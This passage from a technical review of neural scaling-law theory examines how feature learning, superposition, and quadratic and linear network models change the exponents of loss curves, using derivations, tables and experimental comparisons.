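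Their model has 1,024 input features. Feature i is active with probability proportional to i^(-a), and the model must output it multiplied by i^(-b). Without superposition, the loss falls with exponent (a + 2b − 1)/a, which is q_F with a = 2α and b = β, and their simulations confirm this. They then passed the features through a fixed random projection to fewer dimensions, with a ReLU and a trained bias at the output. With this change, the exponent was about 1 for every a, b and width they tried, whereas the spectral formula gives 0.09 for a = 1.1 and b = 0.

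Compression alone can't explain the exponent of 1, since PLRF also compresses its inputs at random and its exponent still depends on the data. Chen and colleagues likewise find that the value 1 appears only with the ReLU and the bias. They don't derive this result, which comes from simulations that all use the same number of features.

The fitted q_K ≈ 1 for language models doesn't clearly support this account, because q_K describes how fast noise fades. The superposition result is about how fast the loss falls, which corresponds more closely to q_F. The fitted values of q_F are between 0.29 and 0.41, far below 1 but close to 1/3, the universal time exponent that Liu and colleagues derived in other work from 2026. A fitted q_F alone can't distinguish a universal 1/3 from a spectral exponent that happens to be similar.

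Changing the data would be more informative. With b = 0, raising a from 1.1 to 2 should increase the exponent from 0.09 to 0.5 if the spectrum controls it, and leave it unchanged if the exponent is universal. The accounts also predict different losses on individual features. In Chen and colleagues' simulations without superposition, common features finish learning when rare ones have barely started, but with superposition the losses on all features fall together. In a language model, one could track the loss separately for common and rare tokens, although tokens correspond only roughly to features.

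## Do the predictions survive when a network learns its own features?

Every formula so far treats the features as fixed. The error after t steps of noiseless gradient descent was (I − ηH)^t e_0, so the resolvent of the single matrix H was enough to compute it. When a network also trains its earlier layers, the matrix changes at every step and the error becomes

e_t = (I − ηH_{t−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_1)(I − ηH_0) e_0

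These factors generally don't commute, so no single resolvent determines their product. Each H_s also depends on all the errors before step s, which makes the dynamics nonlinear.

A network with one weight in each of two layers shows how feature learning changes the loss curve. Suppose the network predicts θmx for a target x with variance 1, and both weights start at 0.1. If only θ learns, the product θm reaches one half at a training time of about 68. If both weights learn, it gets there at 2.3, because each weight speeds up the other as it grows. The curve also changes shape. A single direction with a fixed eigenvalue gives exponential decay, but when both weights learn, the loss is still 0.87 at T = 1 and falls to 0.001 by T = 4.

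When a network learns its own features, fixed-feature theory tends to predict a loss curve that falls too slowly. According to *Spectral Reach* (2026), the scaling curves of deep networks resemble those of fixed kernels, but how to include feature learning in the theory is still an open question.

### A solvable model whose features change

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) adds one trainable matrix to the PLRF model. The prediction is ⟨M Wᵀx, θ⟩, where W is random and fixed and M is a d × d matrix that starts as the identity. SGD trains both θ and M, and the learning rate of M is g times that of θ. If g = 0, M never changes and the model is PLRF. If g > 0, the model can recombine its d initial features and change their relative strengths, but it can't create features outside their span, so the fixed W still causes a loss floor.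 Without the fixed W, even a model of width 1 could fit the target exactly.

The team replaces the resolvent with dynamical mean-field theory. A table with one entry for each pair of training steps takes the place of the number m(z). Each entry describes how the gradient at one step responds to a small push at an earlier step. The table satisfies a matrix version of the fixed-point equation for m, which reduces to the original when we set g = 0 and take a Laplace transform. When g > 0, the table also depends on correlations of θ and of the gradients, which themselves depend on the errors, so we have to solve for all of them together. The equations can be applied to any list of eigenvalues and any target.

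For power-law data, a short argument gives the new exponent. Take a very wide model without SGD noise, and let c be the list of coefficients it has fitted so far, which training moves toward b. Two facts follow from the gradient equations:

- The matrix that governs learning is larger than it would be with fixed features, by a factor between 1 + g|θ|² and 1 + 2g|θ|², depending on the direction.
- The two layers grow together so that |c|² = |θ|² + g|θ|⁴. When |c| is large, |θ|² is therefore close to |c|/√g.

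Let S be the training time that a fixed-feature model would need to reach the same loss. By then the model has fitted the directions up to index S^(1/(2α)), so |c|² is roughly the sum of j^(-2β) up to that index. If β < 1/2, this sum grows as S^(1−q), where q = (2α + 2β − 1)/(2α) is the fixed-feature exponent. The speed of learning then grows as S^((1−q)/2), and S is roughly the actual time T multiplied by this speed. Solving for S gives

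S ~ T^(2/(1+q)) and loss ~ S^(-q) = T^(-2q/(1+q))

Bordelon and colleagues reach the same exponent by repeated correction. A weak feature-learning effect changes the exponent from q to q(2 − q). The new exponent changes the estimate of how fast the features grow, which changes the exponent again. For q = 0.5, the successive values 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.688 and so on converge to 0.667.

If β > 1/2, the sum of j^(-2β) converges, so |c| and the speed of learning stop growing. The loss is lower than with fixed features by a constant factor but has the same exponent. The target's norm in the initial kernel becomes infinite at β = 1/2, so feature learning changes the exponent only for targets that are hard to learn with the initial kernel.

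The time-dependent terms of the four-term law all change in the same way, with T replaced by T^(2/(1+q)) when β < 1/2. The floor keeps its exponent. For hard targets with 2α > 1, the exponents are:

| Exponent | Fixed features | Learned features | Example: α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against training time | (2α+2β−1)/(2α) | 2(2α+2β−1)/(4α+2β−1) | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Loss against compute | (2α+2β−1)/(2α+1) | 2(2α+2β−1)/(4α+2β+1) | 0.33 → 0.40 |
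| Best width against compute | 1/(2α+1) | 2/(4α+2β+1) | 0.33 → 0.40 |

The time exponent can at most double, and it approaches this limit as q approaches zero. The best width grows faster with compute because training finishes sooner and leaves more compute for a larger model. SGD noise still doesn't affect the compute-optimal exponents for hard targets.

In the argument above, the faster decay begins only when g|c|² reaches about 1, at a training time of order g^(-1/(1−q)). For α = 1, β = 0.25 and g = 0.1, this is about 10,000. Bordelon and colleagues' estimate uses the new exponent in place of q, which would put the transition at about 10 million. A short run close to the boundary β = 1/2 could therefore show the fixed-feature exponent even though the features are changing.

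Bordelon and colleagues compared the mean-field equations with simulations of the model, averaged over 32 runs, for hard and easy targets. The curves agreed both at finite width and in the wide limit, and the predicted compute-optimal exponents were accurate.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

The model is linear in its inputs, so its exponents may not apply to ordinary networks. Bordelon and colleagues first tested them on a task whose α and β they could calculate before training. The inputs are points on a circle, and the target is a sum of cosines whose coefficients fall as k^(-s) with frequency k. At initialization, the kernel of a wide ReLU network has eigenvalues that fall as k^(-2), so α = 1 and β = s − 1. For s = 1, the theory predicts a loss of T^(-0.67) instead of T^(-0.5).

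The experiments used networks of depth 4 and width 512, trained on fresh data with different values of s. The spectrum was also varied by raising the ReLU to a power, which makes the eigenvalues fall faster. The measured loss curves followed the predicted exponents closely in every case. For easy targets, networks with weak and strong feature learning had the same late exponent, as predicted. These results are the strongest evidence for the model because none of the exponents were fitted to the loss.

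The predictions for images use the measured spectrum of the initial kernel. On a million generated images of handwritten digits, a convolutional network had q = 0.3, which gives a new exponent of 0.46, and the loss agreed well with it. On CIFAR-5M, the eigenvalues fell roughly as j^(-2) and the target energy beyond index j as j^(-0.15), so q = 0.075 and β ≈ −0.43. Feature learning raises the predicted time exponent there to 0.14.

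Halving the loss requires a run about 10,000 times longer with an exponent of 0.075, but only about 140 times longer with 0.14. The network's loss followed the new exponent at first and later fell even faster, especially with strong feature learning. The kernel's eigenvectors had also rotated toward the task, which the model allows only to a limited extent. The team suggests that the network may be building features outside the span of its initial ones.

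A small transformer trained with SGD on web text also had an exponent about twice as large when its features could change, but this agreement held only early in training.

One prediction of the theory would take little compute to test. Since 2q/(1+q) increases with q, the architecture with the larger q should perform better in both regimes, so comparing kernels at initialization could rank architectures before anyone trains them. Bordelon and colleagues say this needs more testing.

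### Deep linear networks and autoencoders

Deep linear networks are a natural first case for extending this kind of calculation to other networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan let the input dimension, the width and the number of examples grow together. During training, each weight matrix equals its random starting value plus an update built from a few vectors per moment of training, so the equations don't need to include the matrix explicitly. These vectors remain Gaussian in the limit, and the equations form a closed system in their correlations and responses.

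With fixed matrices, we could solve for the response function first and use it to compute the correlations. Training the matrices makes the response depend on the correlations too, so we have to solve for both together. The solutions give the training and test loss at every time. In the paper's plots, these losses match those of wide finite networks, and the test loss falls as the width increases relative to the input dimension. The calculation assumes inputs with equal variance in all directions and doesn't give a power-law exponent.

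Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders*, study a network that compresses its input to a smaller or larger number of hidden units and reconstructs it with the same weights. They classify the possible limits by which of its sizes dominates and find five basic regimes. In four of them, they prove that the training and test losses converge to a deterministic limit:

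| Regime | What closes the equations | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples | The sample covariance is close to the identity | A closed formula in which each eigenvalue of the initial map follows a logistic curve |
| Many hidden units | The initial map is close to a multiple of the identity | An average of logistic curves over the eigenvalues of the sample covariance |
| Few hidden units | The hidden units don't interact, and two numbers describe each one | The test loss can decay exponentially while the training loss falls only as a power law |
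| Few examples | An infinite list of moments, cut off for computation | A numerical solution |
| Large initial weights | No solution yet | Open |

The case with many hidden units is the closest to the fixed-feature formulas. Let ρ be the number of hidden units times the variance of the initial weights. A direction with sample eigenvalue λ has been learned to the fraction

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)e^(-4λT))

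and the test loss is half the average of the squared unlearned fractions. The eigenvalues still determine the whole curve, but each direction follows a logistic curve instead of an exponential one. With ρ = 0.01, a direction with λ = 1 is half learned at T ≈ 1.1, and one with λ = 0.1 at T ≈ 11.

Golikov and colleagues found good agreement on subsets of CIFAR-10. But their test-loss formulas assume equal variances, so the researchers first rescaled the images, which removed most of the power-law spectrum. Their results therefore show that deterministic curves exist for networks that learn features, but don't show which exponents those curves have on natural data.

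### Quadratic networks and phase retrieval

Networks with a quadratic activation are nonlinear in their inputs but still tractable. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies a target that is a weighted sum of squared projections of the input onto perpendicular directions, where the j-th weight falls as j^(-a). The inputs have equal variance in every direction, so only the target follows a power law.

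The network's predictions depend on its weight matrix V only through VVᵀ. Under gradient descent with very small steps, this product obeys a matrix Riccati equation, a quadratic differential equation with a known solution. The equation closes even when the number of directions grows with the input dimension. Each direction stays unlearned for a long time and then becomes learned fairly abruptly, at a time proportional to j^a. After time T, measured in suitable units, the unlearned directions are those beyond index T^(1/a). Adding up their squared weights gives, for a > 1/2,

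loss ~ T^(-(2a−1)/a) + r^(-(2a−1))

where r is the number of hidden units in the trained network. For a = 1, the loss falls as 1/T until it reaches a floor of order 1/r. This is the moving cutoff again, except that a smooth power law now comes from many sudden drops at different times. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) generalizes the idea. If features are learned in steps, and both their growth rates and their contributions to the loss follow power laws, the total loss does too, with an exponent that we can calculate from theirs.

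Feature learning greatly reduces the number of examples needed here. With equal input variances, a fixed kernel needs about v² examples to learn a quadratic function, while SGD in this network needs on the order of v examples, up to logarithmic factors, to learn the first direction. Ben Arous and colleagues prove the SGD result for a version that keeps the network's weight vectors perpendicular to each other.

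*Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a single quadratic unit on power-law data. The label is ⟨x, b⟩², and the network has to recover b up to its sign, a problem known as phase retrieval. The paper assumes 2α > 1 and draws the coefficients of b at random with equal variance, which corresponds to β = 0.

The test loss depends on only two numbers, the variance of the network's projection ⟨x, θ⟩ and its covariance with ⟨x, b⟩. With equal input variances, these two numbers also determine their own rates of change. With a power-law spectrum, their rates involve sums weighted by λ_j², the rates of those sums involve λ_j³, and the list never ends. Braun and colleagues solve the whole list at once as a linear system and reduce it to a Volterra equation for the covariance. Its kernel is a sum of growing exponentials, unlike the decaying memory kernel of SGD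 noise, because a small initial covariance amplifies itself. Training then has three phases:

1. The covariance grows exponentially and reaches a fixed size after a time of order log v. A steeper spectrum makes this faster.
2. The two numbers approach their final values. To come within ε of them takes at most a time of order ε^(-4α/(2α−1)), up to a logarithm. For α = 1, halving ε can take 16 times as long.
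3. The two numbers are nearly constant, and each weight approaches its target as e^(-8λ_j T).

The third phase is the fixed-feature model. The number of learned directions grows as T^(1/(2α)), and the average squared error in the weights falls in proportion to it. The test loss is then close to a multiple of the energy in the unlearned directions. By the moving-cutoff argument, it should therefore fall as T^(-(2α−1)/(2α)), the fixed-feature exponent for β = 0.

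This differs from Bordelon and colleagues' result, in which the model would learn the same coefficients faster than a fixed kernel. Their speed-up comes from a second layer of weights that grows as long as the model keeps learning new directions. In phase retrieval, the learning speed depends on the two numbers that have already settled. Whether training the features changes the late exponent therefore also depends on the architecture. The analysis covers only infinitely small gradient steps and Gaussian inputs, so the effect of SGD noise is unknown.

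Power-law inputs also speed up the early phase for other tasks. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) study inputs that differ from noise only in the phases of their Fourier components, which encode the edges in an image. When all the components have equal variance, online SGD needs more than about N³ examples to detect the difference in N dimensions. With a power-law spectrum, a number nearly proportional to N can be enough, even though both classes have the same spectrum and so can't be separated by it. An effective theory for such tasks would need the inputs' higher-order statistics as well as their covariance.

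### What the spectrum of trained weights reveals

None of these models starts from the trained network's spectrum. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies that spectrum in two-layer networks trained on a finite data set with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. For a quadratic network, finding the best weights is equivalent to a known signal-processing problem, recovering a nearly low-rank matrix from random measurements.

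To get the spectrum of the trained weights, one adds a random symmetric Gaussian matrix of size δ to the target's matrix, subtracts a threshold from every eigenvalue of the sum, and sets the negative results to zero. Two coupled equations determine δ and the threshold from the numbers of examples and dimensions, the label noise and the weight decay.

We can then read the test loss from the spectrum. Eigenvalues that stand out from the bulk are features the network has learned. The bulk of small eigenvalues is fitted noise, and the features hidden in it remain unlearned. Suppose the target's eigenvalues fall as i^(-1), the noise variance is 0.5 and there are 100 examples per input dimension. About 28 eigenvalues then stand out. Using four times as many examples doubles this number. It also halves the unlearned part of the loss, because the sum of the target's squared eigenvalues beyond index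 N is of order 1/N. With suitable weight decay, this part determines how the excess loss scales, so the excess loss falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples. With too little weight decay, the bulk makes the loss rise again as the number of examples per input dimension approaches the input dimension.

The same decomposition explains why practitioners have found that heavy-tailed weight spectra go with good test performance. The heavy tail appears when many of the target's features have risen out of the noise. Defilippis and colleagues found excellent agreement between the predicted loss and simulations with up to 800 input dimensions, including at ratios of examples to dimensions where the underlying equations are only a conjecture. But the inputs again have equal variance, and the theory describes the end of training, so it gives the loss as a function of the number of examples,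 not the training step.

### Measuring the learned spectrum or modeling the change

One way to use deterministic formulas on a network that learns features is to train the network, measure the spectrum of its learned features and insert that spectrum into the fixed-feature formulas. The other is to model how the features change, starting from the spectrum at initialization.

The first approach has good support when the features stay frozen after the measurement. In the tests on pretrained image classifiers described earlier, a formula based on sample eigenvalues accurately estimated the test loss of ridge regression on learned features. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, learned features also kept a power-law spectrum, but the exponent changed. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, argue that the data can't be the only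 source of these power laws, because different architectures trained on the same data produce different ones. They propose a family of random matrices for the features after training, in which the heaviness of the tail depends on both the network's structure and the data. Their model describes the learned spectrum, but its parameters still have to be measured or fitted.

Ridge regression on frozen features is a new training problem, though, and its loss curve is not that of the run that produced the features. In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, even the exponents of the two losses can differ. Late in training, the kernel is essentially the initial kernel multiplied by a growing factor, with an extra boost along the direction already learned. Measuring the kernel at any moment would therefore give the same α as at initialization, and the fixed-feature formula would predict that the loss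 falls as T^(-q) from then on. The actual loss falls faster because the factor keeps growing. For α = 1 and β = 0, training 100 times longer reduces the loss by a factor of about 22, but the formula predicts a factor of only 10.

In this model, we could correct the forecast by measuring the kernel's overall size at several times during training and adding it up to get S. The loss would then follow S^(-q). Testing this on a real network would take little compute. If the loss did not follow S^(-q), that would mean the kernel's eigenvectors or the shape of its spectrum change in ways that affect the loss.

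The second approach can make a forecast before training. For the circle and the digits, its forecast from the spectrum at initialization was right, provided that we used the feature-learning exponent. The fixed-feature exponent was too small in every hard case. On CIFAR-5M, the loss fell faster late in training than the second approach predicted, and there is no formula yet for this faster decay. The other solvable models don't provide one, since most assume equal input variances and the one with power-law inputs has a single hidden unit.

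The choice between the two approaches also affects what we can learn from measured curves. The language-model fits in the previous section gave a time exponent of 0.37 for one training corpus, and translating it into α and β assumed fixed features. If the features instead change as in Bordelon and colleagues' model, the same exponent corresponds to q ≈ 0.23, which implies a harder target relative to the initial kernel. We can't determine from the loss curve alone which translation is correct.
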